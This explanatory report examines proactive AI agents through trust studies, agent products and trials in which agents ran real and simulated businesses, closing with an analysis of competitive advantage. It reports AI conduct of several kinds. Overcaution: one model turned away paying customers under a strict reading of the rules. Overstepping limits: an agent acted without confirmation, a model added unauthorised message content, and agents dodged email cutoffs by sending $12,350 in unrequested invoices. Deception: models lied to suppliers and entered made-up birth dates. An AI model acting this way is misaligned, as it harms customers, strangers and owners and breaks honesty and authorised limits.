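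Claude Opus 5 did best on average, with 65.1 out of 100 for task skill, 51.7% for timing and 52.4% for depth. Every other model scored below 20% for timing. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same family on all the measures, so the skills improve together to some extent. More reasoning helped less evenly, as it raised the task skill of GPT-5.6 Sol from 50.0 to 58.9, but the trust measures, including depth, levelled off.

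Oh and colleagues also asked 30 students and professionals to read scenarios and logs of an agent's week. In one log, a user tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding study sessions to the calendar. The agent asks on day two, but on day four it adds a session without asking, though the session is the right length and clashes with nothing. Across the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them, even though the work was correct. It rose by only 1.27 points when the agent went back to respecting them. In a sequence where the agent behaved well, overstepped once and behaved well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43.

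A false alarm therefore costs more than it first appears to. If an unwanted message leads the café's owner to ignore a later one that would have saved $36, the unwanted message costs $40 in total, and the threshold for sending it rises from 10% to 53%.

Timing mattered about as much to the participants. They accepted correct help in only 26.7% of cases when it competed with what the user was doing, but accepted overnight work in 97.8%, even when it needed correcting in the morning. The exact numbers may not carry over to a workplace, because the 30 participants were all familiar with such tools and rated an agent they had read about but never used. The direction is easy to believe, because work done overnight doesn't interrupt the user, even if the result has flaws.

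In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), twenty human annotators assessed 8,000 responses by ten models to 400 invented everyday situations. In each situation, the model could search the user's files, messages and databases before deciding whether to act. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.9% of the time. Across all ten models, 61.2% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far.

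The models that did best also intervened less. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranked first, took no action in 30% of its responses, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, took none in 32%. Qwen3.8-27B took no action in fewer than 1% and was never marked down for failing to help, but only 55% of its responses were acceptable. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened far more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash at the same points in the same situations, and its acceptability was 15 percentage points lower. However, a larger Qwen model intervened more than a smaller one and did better, so more activity isn't always worse.

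One rejected response is a good argument for enforcing permissions in software. A user's stored authorisation allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly those words. Claude Opus 5.5 was given the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning. These details might have helped the recipient, but the user had not authorised them.

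HALO probably understates how often an agent would bother people in ordinary use. Pei and colleagues built a need into every situation, though at some points the right response was to wait. On a normal day, most events need no response. Suppose 200 events reach an agent in a day and four of them call for help. If the agent responds to all four and to 5% of the rest, about ten of its 14 interventions, or roughly 70%, are unwanted.

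### Products that start work unasked

Some systems that act without being asked have been on sale for about a year. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse, which uses a person's past chats to offer material they haven't requested. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) pointed out that not everyone will want a proactive chatbot.

Dots, which OpenAI launched a year later, can do much more. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, a Dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and learns from its user's feedback. It can work around the clock towards the user's goals. In December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots' competitors include Muse, Meta's agent.

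OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that Dots will "find ways to help before you ask", but its examples vary in how much initiative they involve. A Dot that looks out for apartments within a user's budget is running a search the user presumably set up. A Dot shows more initiative when it notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Nobody asked it to look at old purchases, so it found the opportunity itself. It still asks for consent before acting, which fits the advice about questions that take little effort to answer.

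The internet bill example is harder to classify. OpenAI describes a Dot that catches an unexpected increase and looks for a better deal. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) presents the same example as a standing assignment to watch the bill. If the user gave that assignment, they asked the Dot to flag the increase. A customer may not care about the difference, but it matters to a firm that wants to know whether an agent can find problems nobody thought of.

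Purchases need the user's approval too. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that American Plus subscribers can approve them through the Wallet feature. Ortiz also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Dots was first offered only to higher-paying subscribers partly because of the amount of computing it uses. An agent that keeps looking for useful work uses computing capacity even on days when it rightly finds none.

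Coding agents are a useful comparison because developers have used them for longer. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) compared five deployed products from their public documentation a few months before Dots came out. Four could start on a schedule or after a predefined event. None had a documented way to weigh how disruptive an interruption would be, or to deliberately withhold something it had found to report. The companies may have built such features without describing them, but they mostly advertised more ways to trigger an agent.

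Better timing can improve results in real use. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a two-month study in which an assistant learned from feedback how long to delay its code suggestions. Developers' acceptance of them rose from 4.9% to 18.6%.

### Choosing which work gets done

A clerk who hands an agent a late order has already compared it with everything else that needs doing. The clerk may know that the customer who placed it was angry on the phone last week, or that another customer is about to leave. An agent that chooses its own work can use that knowledge only if somebody has put it where the agent can find it.

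What an agent can observe therefore affects which problems it notices as well as how it solves them. The wholesaler's agent can see every broken-down truck in the tracking feed but has no data showing that a customer has quietly started buying elsewhere, so it will tend to spend its time on trucks. Pei and colleagues provide some evidence that access to records helps. Among responses that only drew the user's attention to something, annotators accepted 59% when the model had read the content of a file or database and 41% when it hadn't. The gap was about nine percentage points when they compared responses at the same points and allowed for differences between models. Even this smaller gap doesn't prove that access caused the improvement, because models may have read more when the case was going well for other reasons.

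The agent's decision also depends on how much the firm tells it each outcome is worth. Suppose the wholesaler's agent can book a £90 truck without asking, but isn't sure the shop needs one. If missing the delivery would lose only the £30 profit on the order, the agent should book only when the probability that the shop needs the truck is above 90 / (90 + 30), or 75%. If the shop has already had three late deliveries and would take £2,000 of future profit elsewhere, the threshold falls to 90 / (90 + 2,000), or about 4%. At any probability between those thresholds, the agent should send a truck to the second shop but not the first. But if a manager enters £2,000 for every customer, the firm will pay for many unnecessary trucks.

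Firms can't rely on the agent to learn these values by itself. Tang and colleagues point out that feedback arrives mainly when the system steps in. The agent can learn from a suggestion the clerk rejects, but it may have nothing to learn from when it stays silent about a shop that needed help. Training only on accepted suggestions also biases the agent towards moments when people easily say yes. To correct this, the wholesaler would have to record complaints and lost customers and link them to the delays the agent said nothing about.

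Initiative therefore adds to what a firm needs, beyond what autonomy requires. To fix one late order, an agent needs information such as the shop's noon cutoff for deliveries. To decide which of forty late orders to fix first, it also needs estimates of what each failure would cost, including failures that draw no complaint. A rival can rent the same agent with the same default settings, but not the wholesaler's history with its customers. The rival may not need that history, though, because any competent wholesaler could list its most important customers. If a rough list leads to nearly the same choices as ten years of detailed records, the records are useful but not much of an advantage.

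## What happened when agents were given businesses to run

The wholesaler's agent chooses among late orders that customers have already placed. Since 2025 several companies have given agents much wider choices, providing them with money and a general instruction to earn more of it. The agent then has to decide what to sell, who might buy it, what to charge and when to stop spending. People still set the goal, but the instruction is so general that most of what the agent does next counts as initiative under Tang and colleagues' definition.

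Nearly all of these businesses have lost money so far. Most of the exceptions already had customers when the agent took over.

### A shop in an office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent was told to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without the agent knowing, also acted as its wholesaler.

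The agent was good at finding suppliers but bad at judging what was worth doing. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. When employees developed a craze for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were almost its only customers. After one of them questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

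Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did better. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, even as the business expanded to New York and London. But almost everything had changed at once, so the results don't show how much any single change contributed. Anthropic used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), rewrote the instructions, and added a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also added two more agents, one to design branded merchandise and one to act as chief executive. The staff who shopped there had also grown tired of pressing for discounts.

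Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures, such as making the agent research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. That is plausible, because the problem with the cubes came from skipping this research. The chief executive probably helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

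People still had to step in. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire a staff member as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

Later versions of the agent seem harder to fool. In 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. When Fortune (2026) tried similar tricks on a newer version, including a forged letter on hotel notepaper, it refused. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once, a more ordinary failure that probably matters more for a shop.

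### A store and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a store in San Francisco. Its founders signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna the task of opening a shop, along with $100,000, a credit card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Claude, decides what to stock and how much to charge (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026), while human employees do the physical work.

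By mid-September the store had $60,000 left, according to an SFGate reporter whose visit Slashdot describes in *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Some of the $40,000 already spent presumably paid for fittings and the first stock. At the same average rate of loss, about $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last seven or eight months, but the lease has more than two years left. The reporter also found that revenue was far below the cost of Luna's computing.

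Accounts differ on how much Luna runs by itself. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and takes harder questions to "the Board". Felix Carson, a clerk at the store, told IEEE Spectrum that "it's almost like I'm running the store", alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna asks him to check something in the back, Carson sometimes ignores the request because he would have to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking to have a loose coaster removed that is actually an electrical cover. Both accounts could be true, because an agent can make dozens of decisions a day while a clerk discards the bad ones. Carson calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off.

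In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna's delay in recommending the dismissal reveals more about initiative than the firing itself, which the news coverage concentrated on. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had issued warnings but had forgotten the policy it wrote itself and needed a reminder. Luna knew the employee was late without being told, but it lacked a reliable way to connect the late arrivals to a rule it had written earlier.

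Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent named Mona negotiated supplier contracts, hired staff and managed purchasing. Whatschat's *Inside Stockholm's AI-Run Café* (2026) identifies Mona's model as Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* has the most favorable verdict in its title, but a busy café can still lose money on wages, rent and waste.

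Andon Labs has been frank about the waste. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes its account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, a mistake a new human manager would have avoided by looking around the kitchen. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches.

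### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

With only one store and one café, we can't tell whether poor results come from a weak model or a bad location. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) comes closer to separating the two, because three leading models each started five businesses under the same conditions. The businesses launched on 30 November 2026 with $1,000 each and had 77 hours to make as much profit as possible.

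The agents had to think of their own products. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each agent had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to start sub-agents. The rules barred them from sending unsolicited messages to potential customers. They also had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

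| Model | Business | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exhibit Volume | 0 | $18 |
| | Shack Atlas | 0 | $30 |
| | Nolan Drawing Office | 0 | $64 |
| | Jolly Take | 0 | $81 |
| | Gathered Portrait | 0 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Tacky & Bright | 0 | $95 |
| | Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | $104 |
| | Rescheck Desk | 4 | $134 |
| | Santa Picked Up | 4 | $177 |
| | Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $503 |
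| Gemini 4 Neon | Pine & Crew | 0 | $130 |
| | ClearLoad | 1 | $265 |
| | Hearthwish | 0 | $273 |
| | Giltpost | 0 | $303 |
| | DayRun Print | 0 | $311 |

Every business lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with the smallest average loss, $89, though it sold nothing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 lost $203 per business and Google's Gemini 4 Neon lost $256.

Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". The calculation was correct, since a business that spent nothing would have beaten all fifteen, but Astra had little evidence for it when it decided. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese account of the results, adds that Andon Labs attributed the conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned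 away paying customers. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times.

Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, worth $698. Most of that came from energy-code reports that builders need for permits and from same-day funeral programmes. It lost $1,013 in total, so it must have spent about $1,711. That is about $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63.

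All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and, at the same average price, roughly $1,640 in revenue. That is only about $70 less than Fable spent, though fulfilling the extra orders would have added to its costs. This gives some support to Andon Labs' view that these models are close to running a profitable business. The comparison is also a little unfair to Fable, because its business had been open for only three days and most of the businesses behind the 4% figure have presumably been open longer.

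Neon was the most willing to proceed alone, and it finished tasks that the other models passed to a person. It also promised customers things it didn't yet have and twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable refused to enter a made-up date, calling it "a false statement about identity".

Five businesses per model are too few to establish the ranking. If the ten results for Astra and Fable were randomly reassigned between the two models, Astra would finish at least this far ahead about one time in eight. Fable's advantage in selling is harder to attribute to chance, since four of its five businesses sold something and only one of the other ten businesses did.

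### What a bare instruction leaves out

Bottleneck Labs, a research company, ran its trials with almost no rules. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first, in which the company gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an iPhone app with 61 users, $350, a computer with full administrator rights and an email account. It told the agent to "Grow this business as much as possible, now" and gave it 24 hours.

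It began sensibly by reviewing the cash, users and subscriptions and finding parts of the app to improve. It then decided that finding users was more urgent than programming. But it couldn't post on sites such as Reddit, and login errors kept it from buying adverts from Apple and Meta. As the deadline approached, it spent $99.50 on 50 paid testers to raise the user count, and set up the campaign to reward them for buying the app. It also sent a lot of email to people who had already been testing the app, and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, finally making the app free. The app finished with 66 users and no new revenue.

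In a second trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account, email and 72 hours. This time the instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The agents sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked public software projects for problems and emailed free reports to their owners. When its email providers cut it off, it kept reaching people by invoicing them through the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices to recipients itself. It billed 50 people a total of $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Its reasoning described this as "a legitimate workaround for delivery". xAI's Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses to sell them a CV-writing service, and also switched to invoices when it reached its email limit. Bottleneck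 Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

Researchers call this kind of failure goal misspecification, meaning that the stated goal leaves out something its author cares about. An agent that compares actions only by the money they might bring in gives no weight to a stranger's annoyance. Under the earlier threshold rule for acting unasked, if a sale is worth $49 and the only cost is a tenth of a cent per email, the agent should write to anyone whose chance of buying is better than about 1 in 49,000, which is nearly everyone. If the owner also counts 50 cents for each unwanted email, to cover complaints and blocked accounts, the threshold rises to about 1%, which few strangers would meet.

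The same thing happened with the other targets. An instruction to grow the business led to paid testers, because they raise the number of users even if they never open the app again. Astra's inactivity in MMM-Bench has a similar cause. Someone who invests $1,000 in a business usually wants to learn whether it could work, but Astra was scored only on profit after 77 hours, so anything it might have learned from advertising didn't count toward its score.

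A longer simulated test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, shows the effect in more detail. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers by email. The model is told, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance." Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had plainly made the number up.

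However, the model that earned the most, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515 and never lied. A simple target allows bad conduct, but models differ in how badly they behave. The Project Vend agent was also told to make a profit, but it gave its stock away instead. Anthropic suspects this is a result of training models to be helpful.

The obvious remedy is to write more rules, and MMM-Bench suggests that this helps. Its agents sent no mass emails or false invoices, and the worst conduct reported was Neon's. The models and tools were also different, so the improvement may not be due to the rules alone. Rules also cause errors, such as when Astra turned customers away.

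### Starting a business and taking one over

The models that did best in simulation were not the best at selling to real people. GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench 2, but its close successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in MMM-Bench. Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422 in the simulation, but Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 real sales. Changes between versions may explain some of the difference, but the two tests also require different skills. A simulated vending machine has customers from the first day, and how much they buy depends on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The agent has to buy stock cheaply, set prices and keep the machine full. In MMM-Bench, the agent had to find out whether anyone wanted the product.

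An office shop has an advantage of this kind too, since the people who pass the fridge every day are potential customers. This may partly explain why the second phase of Project Vend made money and Andon Market, on a street where people can walk past, has not.

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, chose to buy businesses that already had customers. In July 2026, it planned to pay up to $1 million for a small software or online retail business and let its AI run much of it (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). By November it had bought three small digital businesses and put them under Steve, a system of cooperating agents.

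The results so far come from Skyfall itself. One business's monthly revenue has risen by 127.7%, a second's is still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third business is too new to judge, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The first figure is the best result in any of these trials, but it measures revenue, which an agent can raise by spending more on adverts than the new customers bring in. Some of the growth may also have come before the agents took over. Skyfall AI's press release puts the growth at 2.3 times "over the last quarter", but the system had been running the business for only "over two months".

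Skyfall AI says the second business has stabilised after five years of falling revenue. The 3% drop in revenue over two months is not enough to show this, because if revenue had already been falling by 20% a year, it would have dropped by nearly 4% in that time anyway. The better evidence is that the business is gaining customers again after a period with no new paying users.

Steve also has less freedom than the agents in the other trials. Separate software checks each action against the owner's rules before it runs, then allows it (with or without notifying the owner), asks for approval or blocks it. For example, an owner could allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. A similar limit, like the wholesaler's £200 one, could stop an agent from sending $12,350 in invoices.

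Even with customers and rules in place, the agents needed somebody to decide which of them did each task. During a website update, one agent kept assigning a task to another, which kept sending it back, partly because one of them lacked the access to finish it. The system later changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

An agent that takes over an existing business gets records of what customers bought and which promotions failed, as well as income to pay for the next experiment. A new business has to buy that information. Fable's 11 sales at a 1.7% conversion rate imply about 650 clicks, or roughly 130 for each business, which is too few to learn which of several adverts works best. Existing customers are a familiar complementary asset, though the iPhone app showed that a few users aren't enough. In these trials, existing customers may have mattered more than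 the choice of model, but nobody has yet given the same agent both a new and an existing business to run.

### How far to trust the trials

The short runs are weak evidence that agents can't build a business. Many businesses that later succeed would look like failures after 77 hours, because they pay for a website and adverts before they have repeat customers. The runs are better evidence of how agents behave, since Qwen started sending invoices in less than three days. The store has had months, so its losses are harder to excuse.

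MMM-Bench banned unsolicited messages, which a human founder with no reputation would probably start with to find customers. Bottleneck Labs' agents were free to send them, and their 2,797 emails produced no sales. But careful messages to a few well-chosen people might have worked better than mass mailing, so the ban may still have made it harder for the MMM-Bench agents to find customers.

Some of the reported results leave out the cost of computing. MMM-Bench's losses exclude it, so the actual losses were larger. In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, the agents spent about $360 on transactions and $2,800 on running the models, more than they started with. A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra, which a business with a balance of $15,515 can easily afford but one that earns $63 a sale cannot.

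None of the real trials had people run the same business on the same terms, and many people would also lose money if given $1,000 and a long weekend. The simulations offer partial comparisons. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2, roughly four times the best model's balance, though an average shopkeeper might do much worse. Skyfall tested human players in an amusement park simulator it published in late 2025, and they ran a park several times better than the leading models of the time, which are now a year old.

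Most of the testers also have something to sell. Andon Labs offers other companies Pion, the platform that ran the MMM-Bench businesses. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the company's store beyond marketing. A company selling a business platform has little reason to invent losses, so this doesn't cast doubt on them. But it has a reason to stage trials that produce good stories, and an incident like the 120 eggs is a better story than a month of correct orders. Bottleneck Labs has published full records of what its seven agents did, so outsiders can check whether the highlights are typical.

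Skyfall has an incentive to report good results because it wants founders to hand over more businesses to its system. It plans public dashboards showing each business's goals, decisions and measurements, but the businesses will be anonymous, so outsiders won't be able to verify their revenue.

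## Which resources rivals can copy and which they cannot

Most of the agents in those trials ran on models that any company can rent. If one of them works well for the wholesaler, a competitor can have it within days. Jay Barney doubts that AI can pass his test for a lasting advantage. In *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, Wingate, Burns and Barney (2025) expect AI to benefit whole markets without giving any one company a lasting lead.

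### The argument that AI favours nobody

Their argument has four premises:

1. AI is valuable, so every company will want it, and competition will push each of them to adopt it.
2. Every company will be able to get it, because algorithms, training data, hardware, skilled staff and open models are all becoming easier to obtain.
3. A resource gives a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, unique to one company and hard for others to imitate.
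4. A technology that everyone can get is neither unique nor hard to imitate.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and the second premise is the easiest to dispute. Wingate and colleagues support it by pointing out that personal computers, the internet and genetic sequencing eventually reached every company that wanted them. They also list chip factories, which are a poor example because only a few companies can make advanced chips, though any company can buy them. History therefore supports a narrower claim, that companies rarely gain a lasting lead by using a technology, though some do by making it. That is enough for the wholesaler's case, as long as developers keep selling their best models to everyone.

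They also consider what else might keep AI's benefits inside one company, such as capital, better algorithms or talented engineers, and expect all of these to spread to rivals. They think proprietary data offers the best protection but expect that protection to weaken. Artificially generated data is improving, researchers are finding ways to train models on less data, and general-purpose models adapt easily to new tasks. A company would then need only a little data of its own, which its rivals could also easily obtain.

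The remaining advantage is "residual heterogeneity", meaning whatever a company can do beyond what everyone can do. Wingate and colleagues give the example of a group of startups selling AI therapists. They all build on the same few models, so their products end up about equally good, and the lasting advantage goes to a company with, for example, relationships that bring in patients. Wingate and colleagues attribute such differences to human creativity. They wrote about models such as GPT-4, and their remarks about what AI can't do, including solving arbitrary arithmetic problems, are out of date. But their argument doesn't depend on those remarks, because if AI is creative too and every company can rent it, its creativity gives no company an advantage.

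None of the four premises is specific to generative models. Rivals can rent the same agent, run it in the same harness and connect it through the same protocol. Barney's favourite illustration, given in the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, is of several people asking a chatbot for seven toothbrush innovations: "your list of seven is the same as my list of seven". The lists match because everyone made the same request and supplied nothing else. The illustration works less well for agents. If two wholesalers tell the same agent to sort out a late order, it may book different trucks, because it reads each firm's customer records first.

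Wingate and colleagues allow for this when they write that "everyone with similar data will come to similar AI-driven conclusions". Barney and Martin Reeves do too, in a companion article that the BCG Henderson Institute excerpts. They think generative AI is more likely to remove an advantage than to create one, but that it may amplify an advantage that rivals can't replicate with AI. The disagreement is therefore about whether what a firm gives its agent to work with can be such an advantage.

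### How records become part of an agent

Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue in *The Headless Firm* that the context an agent accumulates by specialising in one kind of work passes Barney's test, while the model remains a commodity. In their account, the agent collects the emails, documents and chat threads that the work produces, turns them into tests and feedback, and keeps refining how it acts. It learns, for instance, why certain contracts fail or which clauses delay negotiations.

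They also explain why an agent can't get the same knowledge by connecting to a firm's software. Business applications give other programs access to data, such as an order's delivery date, but not to the ways people handle exceptions. An agent can change the date in the wholesaler's order system, but it won't learn there that the clerks always phone one shop because its owner never reads email.

Suppose the glassware agent books a truck for 3 p.m., and a clerk cancels it and writes "this shop takes nothing after noon". The firm can use that note in three ways. It can add the restriction to the shop's record, where it becomes an instruction for the next order. It can turn the case into a test, which an agent passes if it chooses the morning delivery when given the same order and quotes, and rerun the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions. It can also record what happened afterwards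 to get feedback on whether the clerk was right, since the shop may have hired more staff and now accept afternoon deliveries.

*ESCROW* (2026) describes software that does much of this automatically. It uses a language model to convert reviewers' notes and overrides, logs of the agent's actions, and changes in company policy into test cases. If advice can't be reproduced as a test, the software attaches it to the relevant procedure as background.

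Turning experts' work into useful rules is hard. For *Trace2Policy* (2026), Zha, Wang and colleagues at the delivery company SF Express recorded two auditors at a large carrier as they ruled on appeals about liability for damaged parcels. A language model distilled 476 of the recorded cases into 62 rules. Across five models, agents with these rules made the right decision 69.2% of the time, compared with 70.3% for agents with no rules.

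The rules improved only after eight rounds of examining errors, which uncovered conventions that nobody had written down. One was that a comment beginning with "C:" meant the reviewer was reassigning liability and had therefore approved the appeal. Another was that the system displayed a case's current liability code, which the reviewer might have changed a moment earlier. The auditors knew these things so well that they probably would not have mentioned them in an interview.

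The carrier ran the refined rules as ordinary program code for 22 days, on 3,349 cases. On the cases used to develop them, the rules were right 79.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the language model they replaced. But about three-quarters of appeals succeed, so approving every appeal would have scored 74.6%. On a separate set of cases, the rules scored 77.3% and automatic approval 76.6%, too small a difference to show that the rules were better. The rules did catch some appeals that deserved rejection, which automatic approval never does.

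### Why exceptions matter more to a system that acts

A drafting system can manage without a good record of exceptions because the person who reads the draft often remembers them. Suppose the wholesaler has 1,000 late orders a year, and 50 are for shops with a restriction that makes the obvious truck useless. A drafting system with no record of these restrictions proposes the wrong truck all 50 times. The clerk catches 45 of the mistakes, so the firm wastes five trucks at £90 each, or £450. An agent that also lacks the record and books without asking wastes all 50, which costs £4,500.

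A complete record would therefore save up to ten times as much for the agent that acts as for the system that drafts. If the experienced clerk leaves, the drafting system will also start to cost £4,500 a year, because the clerk's memory will no longer make up for the missing record.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a related distinction between two kinds of company data. An agent can learn what to do from finished work, such as signed contracts and final reports. They expect general models to learn most of this from the vast amount of similar material elsewhere. Records of what experts rejected, and why, are harder to find outside the firm. These include corrections to a draft contract, a senior engineer's reason for blocking a release, and logs of near misses. Catalini and colleagues advise most firms to rent a general model and keep this second kind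 of data to themselves.

For the wholesaler, this makes 50 notes about failed deliveries more valuable than 10,000 entries reading "delivered Friday". Many firms record what happened but not why, because order systems log events automatically, while someone has to type in the reasons. The notes' greater value is a theoretical claim rather than a measured result, but it fits the carrier's experience, where the useful rules came from studying mistakes.

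### What happens to software when agents can write it

Custom software used to be hard to copy partly because it was expensive. In early 2026 investors began to fear that firms would have agents write their software instead of paying for subscriptions, and an index of American software companies fell by about 25% in three months. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) considers this fear overstated for most kinds of business software.

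One reason is that development is the smaller part of software's lifetime cost. Common estimates put operation, maintenance, later changes and retirement at 60% to 80% of the total. If a system costs £100,000 over its life, including £30,000 for development, and agents cut the development cost by 80%, the total falls by only £24,000. Agents also do some of the maintenance, so the full saving may be larger, but the firm still needs people to check the software, secure it and take responsibility when it fails.

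Klotz recommends that firms build simple internal tools that fit their own way of working, and buy regulated software and core systems such as banking platforms, where established vendors have already done the compliance work. The wholesaler might therefore build its own tool for comparing carriers' quotes but keep buying its accounting system.

The quote tool would save the wholesaler money without giving it much of an advantage. If copying the tool previously cost a rival £30,000, agents reduce that to £6,000. Klotz calls this a "rarity paradox" because custom software stops being rare once every firm can afford to build it. Companies that sell packaged software can use the same agents to add a similar feature to their products.

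Klotz suggests that a firm's ability to direct AI development becomes the scarce resource. The firm builds this ability through experience, collections of prompts, and procedures for checking results. Koch and Wellbrock (2026) argue in *The Integrator Advantage* that a firm can buy a model but can't outsource the unwritten knowledge of how its invoices and customer exceptions work. Both papers are conceptual, and neither tests its claim. Prompts and checking procedures are files, so a departing employee could take them to a competitor in minutes.

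Experience moves between firms as well. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, traced AI workers' moves among more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Firms became more productive when they hired from companies that had invested in AI, and the benefit was two to three times as large as the equivalent for traditional IT. But hires brought little benefit unless they came from flat organisations that experimented a lot. The data end before agents were common, but they suggest that a rival can hire some of the ability Klotz describes if it recruits from such organisations.

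### Five resources under Barney's test

| Resource | Valuable? | Rare? | Hard to imitate? | Hard to substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | No, if its developer sells it to everyone | Hard to build, easy to rent | No, other models are often good enough |
| Harness | Yes | Only if the firm has adapted it | No, agents can help write one | No |
| Custom software | Yes, if it fits the work | Less than before | Less than before | Often not, if a packaged product does the job |
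| Operating records | Yes, if they include reasons and outcomes | Partly, since established rivals have their own | Mostly, since nobody can rerun ten years of orders | Uncertain |
| Written process rules | Yes | Rarely | No, once somebody leaks or reconstructs them | No, different rules may work as well |

Written procedures help agents a great deal, but rivals can copy them. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that procedures selected by people raised agents' success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. Short procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation.

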